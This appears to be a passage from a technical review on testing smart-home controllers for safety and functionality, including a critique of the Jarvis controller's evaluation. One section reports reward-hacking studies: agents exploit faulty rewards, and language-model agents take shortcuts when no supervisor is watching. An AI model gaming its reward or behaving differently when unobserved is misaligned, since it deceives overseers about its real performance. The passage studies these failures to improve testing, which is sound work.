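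Research benchmarks usually apply the limit to an average. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, the best algorithm is the one that earns the most reward while staying within the cost limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a common protocol in which a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is within a limit of 5 or 10. It notes that meeting this limit is different from satisfying the constraint in every state. In one robot task in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), a policy met its limit on average during training while half of the sampled states still violated the safety constraint.

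Ranking controllers by safety first, and using functionality only to break ties, requires no weights or limits. This ranking reflects the view that no energy saving justifies an extra night with the door unlocked. It works well when several controllers have no violations. On the winter night in the example home, neither the controller that served its resident nor the one that did nothing had any violations, so functionality determines which ranks higher.

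When the violation counts are above zero, exact ties are rare, so functionality hardly ever affects the ranking. In the table, the rules win because they have three violation days and the layered controller has five. That difference could easily be due to chance, yet it outweighs nine percentage points of savings. The tester could instead treat controllers as tied on safety unless there is strong evidence that they differ, and the layered controller would then win on savings. However, such ties can be inconsistent, because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly safer than C.

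One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The Pareto front excludes only dominated controllers, since there is no reason to choose them. The rules save more than doing nothing and have fewer violations, so doing nothing is excluded. The other three controllers form the front because switching between any two of them improves one score and worsens the other. *SB-TRPO* (2025) similarly lists reward and the probability of safety for each method and greys out the dominated pairs.

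Researchers can report the front without deciding how much weight a violation should carry, so it suits published results. But the front doesn't identify a single best controller, and it becomes less selective as measures are added. With separate scores for energy, comfort, delay and three levels of violation, nearly every controller is best on some measure and so stays on the front.

A tester can combine these methods. For example, they might set a strict limit on violations that endanger life, weight nuisances such as a chiming doorbell, and publish the separate scores so that a household with other priorities can choose a controller based on them.

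### Scoring success and safety in the same episode

Suppose a controller completes its task in 90% of episodes and avoids violations in 90%. A reader might assume that it does both about 90% of the time. In 100 episodes, there are ten task failures and ten episodes with a violation. If these are the same ten episodes, the controller succeeds safely in 90. If they are all different, it succeeds safely in only 80. In general, when the two shares are p and q,

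p + q − 1 ≤ share with both ≤ the smaller of p and q

and the lower bound is zero if p + q is less than 1. The range widens as the scores fall. With 60% on each, the controller could be both successful and safe in anything from 20% to 60% of episodes.

In homes, task failures and safety violations may well occur in different episodes. A controller that does not act on a request to open the door fails the task but keeps the house locked. If it opens the door and does not lock it again, it completes the task but commits a violation. The tester should therefore mark each episode as successful or not and safe or not, and report the share of episodes that are both successful and safe.

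Savings need the same treatment. The learned controller in the table saved 22%, but part of that could come from its 40 violation days, for example if it switched off equipment that should have stayed on. The tester can calculate savings on the clean days alone, comparing each with the baseline on the same day. Without that same-day comparison, a difference might only reflect milder weather on the clean days.

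### When the reward and the real goal differ

Leike and colleagues gave each of their test environments two scores. The agent, the program that learns, sees the first score, called the reward. It never sees the second, the performance function, which measures what the designers wanted. When the two scores agree, a failure means that the agent has not coped with the situation, but when they differ, the agent can learn to earn a high reward while doing the wrong thing.

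The environments are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In one, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers wanted the boat to complete laps, but it can earn as much by moving back and forth across one tile. In another, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. Stepping onto a bucket tile makes all the plants look watered, even dry ones. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms for a million steps in each environment. In these two environments and two others, the algorithms earned high rewards but scored poorly on the hidden measure.

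The hidden score combines the goal and safety into one number, so an agent that does nothing, and is therefore safe, can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Leike and colleagues designed the score, including its weights, separately for each environment. They also dropped the worst quarter of their training runs to reduce noise, but a safety test of home controllers should keep those runs.

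*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) later applied the same split to language models, presenting the grids as text without explaining the goal. In one environment, an agent loses 30 points on both scores for taking a shortcut when a supervisor is present, but only on the hidden score when the supervisor is absent. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. Some failures of this kind may happen because the model doesn't know the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, out of a maximum of about 45.

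Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward alone. In the boat race, the two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 with a hidden score near zero. In the supervisor environment, the largest started near the bottom on both scores and reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. They stress that training widened the gap between the scores, but in the supervisor environment it also improved the hidden score. A tester should therefore look at the hidden score as well as the gap.

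A controller can also get a good hidden score by accident. One model scored well on accepting interruptions because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect. Similarly, a home controller might keep the door locked all night only because it can't operate the lock. A scenario in which it has to open the door would test whether it can.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the grids and adds text scenarios that place the same hazards in ordinary computer work, such as moving a database or handling support tickets. A home testbed can have the same structure, with the controller's training reward as the visible reward and the tester's own measures of functionality and safety as the hidden performance. If reward keeps rising during training while those measures stay flat or fall, the controller is probably exploiting a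 fault in the reward.

If the reward depends on the thermostat's reading, a controller can earn it by warming only the corner where the thermostat hangs. The tester should therefore score comfort from the simulated temperature of the rooms people are using.

Smaller mismatches between reward and score are common. In the trial by Ruddick and colleagues, the electricity bill included the monthly peak charge, but the reinforcement-learning controller's reward did not. This omission is not the main reason for the controller's poor result, because most of its extra cost came from taxes and distribution charges, which the reward did include. Still, a tester who finds such a mismatch should report which part of the score the reward omitted.

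### Whether safety really costs functionality

In the four-controller table, adding the safety layer removes 35 violation days and reduces savings by five percentage points. Some of the lost savings may come from false blocks, and a more accurate layer would recover them. Other savings may have been possible only by violating a safety property, so no safe controller could keep them.

A property's true effect on functionality is the difference in functionality between the best possible controller without it and the best possible controller with it. On the winter night in the example home, keeping the smoke alarm on uses 0.065 kWh, or 1.3% of the 5.065 kWh that the useful controller consumes. If a controller that keeps the alarm on uses 20% more energy than another controller, the alarm accounts for very little of the difference.

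Several results suggest that an apparent trade-off can come from a weak controller. The predictive controller in *ThermoForce* improved both comfort and energy use, so BOPTEST's own controller was not on the Pareto front. TreeC matched the cost of the rules but exceeded the grid limit far less. Tomilin and colleagues point out that, in their robot tasks, better strategies can earn higher rewards while staying within the safety limit.

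Other results look more like a real tradeoff. *Feasible Actor-Critic* found that reward and safety conflicted in its robot tasks, in line with earlier work. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) changed two constants in a heating controller and tested it on a simulated office. Energy use fell to between 0.68 and 0.99 times its previous level, but discomfort rose to between 1.5 and 3.8 times. This was a single exploratory run, and it shows only that one controller saved energy by reducing comfort. A different controller might have done better on both.

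To estimate the trade-off, the tester can tune each kind of controller to several violation limits and plot the savings it achieves at each. If the best savings hardly change between a limit of zero and a limit of ten days per 1,000, there is little reason to accept the higher limit. For a model as small as the example home, a program can compute the best possible savings at each limit exactly. For a larger home, the plot shows only the best savings achieved so far, and a new controller that saves more with fewer violations would show that part of the apparent trade-off came from weaknesses in the older controllers.

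## A worked case: the Jarvis evaluation

This section examines Jarvis, the controller that Mudgerikar and Bertino presented in 2020, because its evaluation covers both safety and functionality and reports a perfect safety score. Jarvis runs the home using deep Q-learning but may take only actions that occurred during a supervised learning phase. *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT* (Abuserrieh and Alalfi, 2022) compares about 30 tools, most of which check or block what other programs do, whereas Jarvis also chooses the actions.

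### How Jarvis decides what it may do

The residents start and supervise the learning phase. They operate the devices themselves or approve actions as they come up, and they are responsible for making sure everything Jarvis records satisfies the home's safety properties. According to Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2025 review, each record pairs the state of the whole home with the action that followed. In the example home, the state might be "door unlocked, heater low, window closed, alarm on, valve closed, residents awake" and the action "lock the door".

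Some records are flukes, such as a sensor dropping out for a minute or somebody pressing the wrong switch, which the review calls benign anomalies. Residents label examples of them, either as they happen or afterwards, and a small neural network trains on the labels. Jarvis uses the network to filter the recorded data so that it doesn't treat harmless slips and malfunctions as dangers.

Jarvis then counts how often each remaining pair occurred. Pairs whose count exceeds a threshold go into a table of permitted steps, all with the same probability, and every other pair gets a probability of zero. For example, with a threshold of five and a 28-day learning phase, turning the heater down at bedtime will probably qualify, but opening the bedroom window on Sunday mornings will not, because it happens only four times.

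Jarvis does its Q-learning in a simulated copy of the home, where it runs many episodes and learns from random batches of its past experience. It explores only within the table, so it can switch off the smoke alarm only if the residents did so more than five times in the same state.

### What Jarvis tries to maximise

Within the table, the reward determines which action Jarvis prefers. Nobody can write down exactly what a warm room or a delayed washing machine is worth to a household, so Jarvis estimates it from the residents' stated priorities and past behaviour:

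R(S, A, t) = Σⱼ fⱼ Fⱼ(s, a, t) − (I / kT) Σᵢ ωᵢ(sᵢ, a) (t − t′)

Each Fⱼ is the score for one goal, such as low energy use, low cost or a comfortable temperature, on a common scale, and fⱼ is the weight the residents give that goal. The second term, the dis-utility, represents the residents' discomfort and waiting. For device i, ωᵢ is the penalty per time step for delaying an action, and t − t′ is the gap between now and when the residents would normally have taken it. T is the length of the episode, I is the interval between decisions and k is the number of devices.

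For example, in an hour-long episode with five devices and a decision every minute, I/kT is 1/300. If the residents weight energy and temperature at 0.5 each, and the controller scores 0.8 on energy and 0.4 on temperature, the weighted score is 0.6. The residents usually turn on the heater ten minutes into the hour, but at minute 40 it is still off. If ω for the heater is 1 and no other device is late, the 30-minute delay lowers the reward by 30/300, or 0.1, to 0.5.

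The same delay in a home with 50 devices adds a penalty of only 0.01, because the formula divides by the number of devices. A controller there could leave a resident cold for half an hour with almost no penalty. Jarvis has a setting that balances utility against dis-utility, which can correct this, but someone has to retune it for each home. Taken literally, the formula also rewards the controller for acting early, because heating the room before the usual time makes t − t′ negative. Anyone implementing it should set a floor of zero or use the absolute difference.

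Dis-utility measures departure from habit, not discomfort. Residents who always kept the bedroom too hot would register as unhappy if Jarvis cooled it to a temperature they liked better.

### The published results

Mudgerikar and Bertino report that Jarvis detected all 214 violations in a set they describe as manually crafted and collected from earlier work. It also correctly separated 99.2% of benign anomalies and malfunctions from safety violations. On real smart-home datasets, it did better than normal device behaviour at reducing energy use and cost and at managing temperature.

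The paper's abstract and the 2025 review both report these results, but neither names the datasets or gives figures for the energy, cost and temperature gains. The abstract of Mudgerikar's dissertation has no figures either. The review calls the advantages "significant", which could mean a saving of 3% or 30%. A household would want to know the size of the saving before deciding whether to supervise the learning phase for a month. Abuserrieh and Alalfi list SmartThings as the source of Jarvis's evaluation set.

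### What 214 out of 214 shows

Jarvis presumably detected a violation when a step was missing from its table. The residents had made sure that every step in the table was safe, and all 214 test cases were unsafe. Unless the residents made a mistake, none of the 214 could be in the table, so Jarvis would catch them all almost by construction. An empty table would also catch all 214, but the controller would never be able to do anything.

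Even a table filled at random would come close. The example home has 6,912 state-action pairs. Suppose the learning phase permits 60 of them. If 60 pairs chosen at random replaced those, and the 214 violations were spread evenly across all the pairs, the table would permit about two violations and block the other 212. Its detection rate would be 99%, even though random selection uses no information about safety.

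Jarvis's developers later showed that a perfect detection rate can mean little. In *A Security-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Software Defined Networks*, Mudgerikar, Bertino and colleagues adapted Jarvis to computer networks, where the controller decides how much of each user's traffic to let through. They trained four kinds of attack detector on recorded traffic, then tested them on familiar attacks and on a second set that combined modified versions of those attacks with three attacks kept out of training.

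| Detector | Accuracy on familiar attacks | Accuracy on modified and held-out attacks | Attack episodes flagged | Harmless episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.9% | 53.2% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 53.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Deep neural network | 97.2% | 70.3% | 100% | 72.8% |
| Deep Q-network | 88.3% | 59.5% | 94% | 42.4% |

The accuracy columns refer to one-second intervals. The last two columns refer to whole one-minute episodes in a harder test with unknown attacks and noisy data. In that test, the decision tree detected every attack episode but also raised an alarm on nearly every harmless one. The deep Q-network had the lowest accuracy on familiar attacks and missed 6% of the attack episodes, but it was the only detector that raised false alarms on fewer than half of the harmless episodes.

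Network traffic differs too much from a home for these percentages to apply to Jarvis. The comparison with held-out attacks still applies because people wrote the 214 violations, like the familiar attacks, with particular hazards in mind.

If the 214 violations had been a random sample of those Jarvis will meet, the zero-violation bound would put its miss rate at no more than 3/214, or 1.4%. They were not, so the bound doesn't apply to a real home. Some may also be near-duplicates. Suppose they are all variations on 36 safety properties, the number in IoTGuard's list, and that Jarvis catches either every variation of a property or none. The test would then contain only 36 independent cases, and the bound would rise to 8% even with random sampling.

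### What the 99.2% leaves out

The result for benign anomalies is more informative, because neither an empty table nor a constant alarm could achieve it. Jarvis still misclassifies 0.8% of these anomalies as violations. In a home with 50 benign anomalies a day (an assumed figure that includes brief sensor dropouts), that is 0.4 false alarms a day, or 146 a year. A home with five anomalies a day would have about 15 false alarms a year. If the home with 146 false alarms also has one real violation a month, only 12 of its 158 alarms a year are real, and residents will probably stop looking at them.

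The number of anomalies in the test also matters. An accuracy of 99.2% could mean 992 correct out of 1,000 or 124 out of 125. At 50 anomalies a day, the 95% interval is about 60 to 290 false alarms a year with the larger test and about 4 to 800 with the smaller one.

Users supplied both these anomalies and the training labels. Unless the test anomalies differed in kind from the training ones, the figure is weak evidence of performance on new kinds of harmless behaviour, such as a guest making tea at three in the morning.

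Nor is 0.8% the false-block rate. The network could correctly classify an action as harmless and the action could still be missing from the table, because it happened too seldom to pass the threshold or never happened at all. The tester can estimate how often residents will do something new from the learning data alone. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next action is one nobody has recorded is roughly

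number of pairs seen exactly once / total number of recorded actions

If the residents took 1,000 actions in 28 days and 40 of the pairs occurred exactly once, about 4% of their future actions will be new. The table would forbid the controller from taking any of these, which come to ten a week. The true number of legitimate actions outside the table is higher, because the table also excludes those that occurred between one and five times. Researchers could check this directly by recording for another month after the learning phase and counting how many of the residents' own safe actions fall outside the table.

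### Actions the learning phase never contained

The most serious gap is in emergencies. Suppose a fire starts while everyone is asleep behind a locked door, and the household wants the controller to unlock the door. A smoke emergency that occurs once in ten years has less than a 1% chance of happening during a 28-day learning phase. The table almost certainly won't contain a step that unlocks the door in that state, so Jarvis can't take it, however large the reward. Residents can presumably still turn the lock by hand, but that doesn't help someone who is unconscious or can't reach the door.

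Practising for emergencies during the learning phase is hard because the household has to repeat the drill in many different states. With a smoke reading added, the example home has 12 states in which the residents are asleep, there is smoke, the door is locked and the alarm is on, one for each combination of the three heater settings, two window settings and two valve settings. Exceeding a threshold of five in every one would take six night-time fire drills per state, or 72 in total. A one-line written exception could instead permit unlocking whenever there is smoke.

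Jarvis may also be unable to repair a violation that someone else causes. If a household always locks the door before going to sleep during the learning phase, the table has no entries for the state "door unlocked, residents asleep", not even one for locking the door. If a resident later forgets to lock it, Jarvis has no permitted response, at least as the review describes the table. The 214 detected violations would not reveal this problem if the test measured only whether Jarvis recognised unsafe steps.

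Larger homes make ordinary safe actions rare too, because the table records the state of every device. If the example home had ten more lamps, locking the door at bedtime would become a separate pair for each combination of lamp states. If no combination recurs on more than five of the 28 nights, none of the pairs passes the threshold and the controller may never lock the door. The paper's abstract calls Jarvis scalable. Supporting that claim would require measuring false blocks in homes of increasing size. A table that ignored irrelevant devices would need far fewer examples, but someone would have to decide which devices are irrelevant to the lock.

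### Safe benefit and unsafe benefit

The published comparisons set Jarvis against one opponent on safety and a different one on functionality.

| Jarvis compared with | Safety | Functionality |
|---|---|---|
| Normal device behaviour | Not stated | Better |
| Unconstrained reinforcement learning | Better | Not stated |

The abstract and the review leave two of the four cells empty. The first matters because residents who operate their own devices may already commit very few violations, so a controller that saves energy could still make their home less safe. The second would show how much functionality the table takes away, since an unconstrained controller in the same simulator can do everything Jarvis can and more. Jarvis's safety advantage over that controller is unsurprising if the controller's reward didn't discourage violations.

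Mudgerikar's dissertation addresses this problem by changing how much the controller explores what the abstract calls "safe and unsafe benefit state spaces". A safe benefit is presumably one the controller can obtain without breaking a safety property, such as saving energy by turning off the heater in an empty house. An unsafe benefit would require a violation, such as switching off the smoke alarm overnight to save 0.065 kWh.

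A tester can separate unsafe benefits from safe ones by running three controllers in the same simulated home. Suppose an unconstrained controller saves 6 kWh a day, one barred only from violating safety properties saves 5.5 kWh, and one restricted to a Jarvis-style table saves 4 kWh. The unsafe benefit is 0.5 kWh. The other 1.5 kWh is a safe benefit that the table blocks because the residents never demonstrated the necessary steps. Comparing only the first and last controllers would overstate the savings lost to safety by a factor of four.

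The network version of Jarvis treats unsafe benefit differently. It has no table of forbidden steps, and its reward combines functionality F with a security score D:

R = (1 − δ) F + δ D

This is a weighted sum, so if δ is too low, the controller can learn to let suspicious traffic through. Mudgerikar and colleagues say that the right δ depends on the users and the network and is not trivial to find. In the home version, no weight on energy can make a forbidden step worthwhile, so residents can change their priorities without affecting their safety.

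### Limits the developers acknowledge, and the case for the design

Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani write that Jarvis chooses its actions from the current state and the time within the episode, and that complex homes may need a longer history. For example, a water valve might stay open for ten minutes while somebody showers. The learning phase records "valve open, leave it open" ten times, so the table permits it. If a pipe bursts and nothing in the recorded state changes, the valve can stay open for ten hours, because each of the 600 one-minute steps is permitted. Jarvis could distinguish the shower from the burst pipe if the state included the minutes since the valve opened, but 60 possible values would turn the example home's 144 states into as many as 8,640, each of which needs its own examples. Such detail means more states and more computation, as the review acknowledges.

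The learning phase also takes effort, and the review proposes to shorten it by reusing safety rules from another home. A program such as FastLAS, which looks for the shortest set of rules that explains a collection of examples, would first generalise the reused rules. A short training phase in the new home would then keep the rules that the residents' actions confirm, discard the rest, and add new ones where needed. Short general rules would solve the problem of the ten lamps. But the procedure as described would discard a rule about unlocking the door in a fire in any home that didn't have a fire during training, so emergency rules need to be exempt from being discarded this way.

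Jarvis has two other limits, both related to speed. It controls the whole home from one central program, which is unsuitable for devices that must react immediately. The review suggests putting a small decision program on each device and updating it from the central one. Reinforcement learning also takes a long time to settle on a good policy, so the review suggests transferring experience from another home and filling the gaps with synthetic data. Either change would create a new policy to test, and putting programs on devices adds the risk that a device runs with outdated safety rules.

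Even so, there is a good argument for forbidding whatever the residents have not demonstrated. A hand-written list protects only against the hazards its writers thought of. Jarvis blocked 214 violations from earlier work without a separate rule for each, and the same mechanism would block many hazards that nobody has listed, provided the residents never caused them during learning. This approach also adapts to the household. A family that never wants the controller to touch the oven can just leave the oven out of the learning phase.

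The design's mistakes also tend to be the less harmful kind. If a controller wrongly refuses to dim the lights or start the heater, a resident can do it by hand in a few seconds, but if it wrongly unlocks the door at night, nobody may be awake to notice. Residents could also approve harmless steps after the fact, as IoTBox allows. Refusal is itself dangerous for a much smaller set of actions, such as unlocking the door in a fire, closing the valve on a burst pipe or locking a door that somebody left unlocked. A household could write permissions for these by hand, and the tester could check each one by starting an episode in the emergency and recording whether the controller acts.

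## Why a controller can pass every prepared scenario and still fail

A prepared scenario tests a controller against a hazard that someone anticipated, such as a burst pipe that requires it to close a valve. A controller can pass every such test and still fail in an occupied home. It may respond to the wrong cue, lack information it needs, fit the test set too closely or depend on an error in the simulator. Residents may also behave differently once they live with it. Each of these problems leaves a sign an evaluator can look for.

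### A cue that coincides with the goal

Suppose the controller has to unlock the door when the resident of the example home arrives, and the resident arrives at 18:00 in every test. A policy that unlocks the door at 18:00 scores 100%, and so does a policy that unlocks it when the resident arrives. The two policies behave differently only in situations that the tests leave out.

| Situation | Unlock at 18:00 | Unlock on arrival | In the tests? |
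|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00, resident at the door | Opens | Opens | Yes |
| Another time, nobody there | Stays locked | Stays locked | Yes |
| 18:00, resident travelling | Opens an empty house | Stays locked | No |
| 16:00, resident at the door | Leaves the resident outside | Opens | No |

Ten thousand simulated evenings with the resident arriving at 18:00 can't distinguish a policy that follows the clock from one that responds to the resident's arrival any better than one evening can. The reward is correctly given for letting the resident in, and the clock policy receives all of it.

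In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, a program still acts competently outside its training conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced it deliberately in CoinRun, a simple video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. In a home, a capability failure is easier to notice because a device jams or a command returns an error, whereas the lock works normally when the clock policy unlocks an empty house.

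An average success rate can hide the problem, because some successes happen by chance. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a baseline that kept moving right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5%. The baseline scored that high because the coin was often on its path. A home test also needs a baseline that ignores what the controller is meant to detect. If arrivals are spread evenly between 17:00 and 19:00, a controller that unlocks the door at 18:00 and locks it at 18:30 lets the resident straight in a quarter of the time without detecting anyone.

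The evaluator can find the cue by separating it from the goal. One test moves the resident's arrival to 16:00 and changes nothing else, and another keeps the clock at 18:00 and removes the resident. If the controller unlocks at 18:00 in both tests, it has learned the cue. Sometimes there are several possible cues, and one test isn't enough to distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues' agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggested that its goal was to move right.

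Guessing in advance which cue a controller will follow is unreliable. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour instead of shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, with most of the agents trained in two stages that had different goals. They then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. In these tests, shape usually mattered more than colour.

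Brown and Young also found that the agents' choices were largely predictable. When they gave each object a single score per agent, the scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs left out of the fitting. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. These were toy mazes, but the result is a reason to ask about a home controller's full training history. A controller trained first on fixed schedules and later on varied ones may still rely partly on the clock.

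### How often the cue and the goal must separate

Varying the training situations helps, and sometimes surprisingly little variation is needed. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But a maze agent trained with cheese near one corner still used the location as a cue unless the cheese was spread over quite a large region.

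*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) varied the share of training levels in which the cue and the goal pointed to different behaviour, using three maze tasks. In two tasks, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, a share of 1% was enough to prevent this.

They also prove why a small share of situations where the cue and the goal disagree may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score in each situation is 1 and the worst is 0. If that share is α, a policy that follows the cue averages at most α below the best, because it loses nothing where the cue and the goal agree. Training rarely finds the exact best policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the one that follows the cue.

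For example, if 1,000 training evenings include five travel days, the clock policy handles the other 995 correctly. Training that stops within 1% of the best score may not remove this policy, and a test with the same mix of evenings and a 99% pass mark would accept it. The evaluator should therefore report travel days separately, because the clock policy scores 0 out of 5 on them.

### Facts the controller can't observe

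Suppose a controller works out who is home from the residents' phones. Out of 100 evenings when both phones are away, the house is empty on 95 and has a guest on the other five. If none of the controller's other inputs reveal the guest, it has to treat all 100 evenings alike. Turning the heating off leaves the guest cold five times, and leaving it on wastes energy 95 times. More training can't fix this, because the controller's inputs don't show whether a guest is there.

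A controller can fail because its observations leave out information it needs. Two situations may then look identical to the controller but require different actions. A simulator records the true state as well as the observations, so a program can search the logs for such pairs, but it can find pairs involving guests only if the simulator includes guests. If the same failure appears with every training method and every seed, that also suggests the observations are missing information.

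A controller can infer some of what its sensors miss by remembering earlier readings. For example, two rooms may both be at 20 °C, but the one with cold walls will cool much faster when the heater goes off. *ADAPT* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that sensors don't measure this stored heat, and that a heating command may take several control intervals to show its effect. A controller that remembers the past few hours can estimate the stored heat, but memory doesn't help it detect a guest who has triggered no sensor.

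Residents' preferences are also partly hidden. Elmalaki notes that the same person, in the same mood and doing the same thing, may want a different temperature on another day. A prepared scenario that fixes the preferred temperature at 21 °C doesn't test how the controller handles such changes.

### Tuning against the same tests

A developer who runs the same scenarios many times will tend to keep whatever scores well on them, even if it works no better elsewhere. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a controller, each of which would handle 90% of all situations correctly. On a set of 100 scenarios, their scores will vary by a few points through luck. The developer releases the version with the best score, which will be about 95% on average, but that version will still handle only about 90% of new scenarios correctly.

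Deliberate fixes have a larger effect. If the developer changes a threshold after each failure until all 100 scenarios pass, the 100% score mainly reflects those repeated adjustments. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) cites this kind of overfitting to shared benchmarks as a reason to build new ones.

The evaluator can detect overfitting to the prepared scenarios by writing new ones in the same style and comparing the scores. A large drop on the new scenarios suggests that the developer has fitted the controller to the test set. Recording how many versions have run on each scenario also helps, because passing a scenario that 50 earlier versions have already faced is weak evidence that version 51 will handle new ones.

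Tuning a controller on one building can also fail to improve its control of another. *Very Exciting* (2026) tests predictive controllers in simulated buildings absent from their training data. It omits the usual tuning because results on the original buildings don't indicate how well control will work in the new ones.

### Errors in the simulator

Training favors whatever behavior earns the most reward, so a controller can learn to exploit simulator errors that increase its reward. Suppose a simulator models the fresh air from an open window but not the heat that escapes. The best policy in that simulator keeps the window open all winter, because this improves the air without any penalty. In a real house, the same policy would make the rooms cold and the heating expensive. Suman and colleagues mention an agent that won a game by exploiting its physics engine, but how often home controllers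 do the same is an open question.

The clearest sign of a simulator error is a result better than physics allows. If a house loses heat at 2 kilowatts for five hours, keeping it warm takes 10 kWh of heat. If a controller keeps it warm with only 6 kWh from the heater, the other 4 kWh must come from sunlight, appliances, people or heat stored in the walls. If those sources don't add up to 4 kWh, the simulator has an error.

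The evaluator can also change a detail that should make no difference, such as calculating temperatures every 30 seconds instead of every minute. If the controller's savings then disappear, they came from the way the simulator does its calculations. Running the controller in a second simulator with different code is a stronger check, although both simulators may omit the same thing.

### Residents who change their habits

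In most prepared scenarios, the residents follow a script. Like recorded residents, they don't react to the controller, whereas real residents do. Suppose a controller fails to lock the door on one night in 50. At first, the residents check the door and catch nine in ten of these failures, so it stays unlocked on less than one night a year. After months of finding it locked, they stop checking, and it stays unlocked on about seven nights a year. The controller hasn't changed, and a test in which the residents always check the door would still give a result of less than one night a year.

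Suman and colleagues' experiment with simulated residents shows a similar problem with comfort. They trained each resident alone for 350 episodes and then for another 150 with the smart home, which had learned from resident A. Resident B had the same kind of reward as A but slightly different temperature preferences. C and D had a narrower comfort range and an extra reward for leaving an uncomfortable room. The table shows how many steps each resident spent adjusting temperature and humidity, and the average reward each earned.

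| Simulated resident | Steps alone | Steps with the smart home | Reward alone | Reward with the smart home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

Someone who tested only A and B would conclude that the smart home saves its residents effort and would miss the disturbance in C. The results for D are less certain because part of the paper's text describes an improvement where its table shows the opposite.

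An evaluator can check whether residents adapt to the controller by running long episodes with simulated residents who learn, then comparing the first weeks with the last. Changes in how often residents check a lock, override a setting or leave a room are warning signs. If the controller's score depends heavily on which resident model the simulator uses, passing with one model is weak evidence of how it will perform in a real household.

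### Heating controllers in unfamiliar buildings and weather

Studies of heating and cooling give some idea of how much performance changes outside the training conditions. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) trained one controller in a single simulated zone (a room or group of rooms) and another in zones with varying insulation, heat pumps and other properties. They tested both in the original zone and in one with different thermal properties. The table rescales their results so that a constant temperature setting has a cost of 100 in each zone. Cost includes energy, discomfort and pushing the equipment to its limits.

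| Controller | Original zone | Changed zone |
|---|---|---|
| Constant temperature setting | 100 | 100 |
| Trained in one zone | 27 | 82 |
| Trained in varied zones | 30 | 40 |

In the original zone, the controller trained there performs slightly better than the other controller. In the changed zone, it loses most of its advantage over a constant setting, and the other controller's cost is about half as high. An evaluator who tested only in the original zone would have picked the wrong controller for the changed one. The comparison covers a single changed zone after a preliminary training run, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

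Taboga and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of 100 simulated houses and compared these specialists with two general controllers trained on other houses. One general controller also received facts about the building, such as its floor area and year of construction, and had a better median score than the other. Both general controllers kept most houses close to the target temperature but did badly in a few, while the specialists performed consistently. An evaluator who tested only ten houses could easily have missed the bad cases.

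Controllers sometimes work well in conditions they weren't trained for. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) tested a heating and cooling controller trained for Beijing in other simulated cities. It did slightly worse than locally trained controllers in New York and London, but about as well or better in Hong Kong and Singapore. Controllers trained in cities with more variable temperatures may transfer better, perhaps because Beijing's seasons include weather like Singapore's, but not the reverse. Yang and colleagues moved controllers between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona. They report that performance dropped only slightly with their own method, which adds a heat-balance equation to the learned model, and dropped more with models that learned from data alone.

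The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a controller that saved 5–12% of heating energy across four scenarios with different weather, occupancy and temperature settings. Another controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based alternative during two months in a real building, without using more energy. But the review cites a survey in which only 11% of studies had tested controllers in real buildings, so most evidence of successful transfer still comes from moving controllers from one simulation to another.

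A heating controller can do slightly worse in a new house and still be useful. A lock controller that has learned the wrong cue fails without a gradual decline as warning, because the door is either locked or unlocked.

### The case for prepared scenarios

Prepared scenarios are still the best test for several purposes. They can target a known hazard directly, even a rare one such as a fire at night, and they are easy to inspect. A resident or insurer can read "smoke at 03:00, door locked, two people asleep" and judge whether the expected response is right, which is much harder with a thousand randomly generated nights.

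Prepared scenarios are especially good at catching regressions, which are faults introduced by an update, because they can be repeated exactly. Suppose two versions of a controller each have a true pass rate of 90% and are tested on different sets of 100 random scenarios. Their scores will often differ by four points or more by chance, so a small decline is hard to detect. If both versions instead run the same 100 scenarios in a repeatable simulator, a single scenario that the old version passed and the new version fails is enough to identify a regression.

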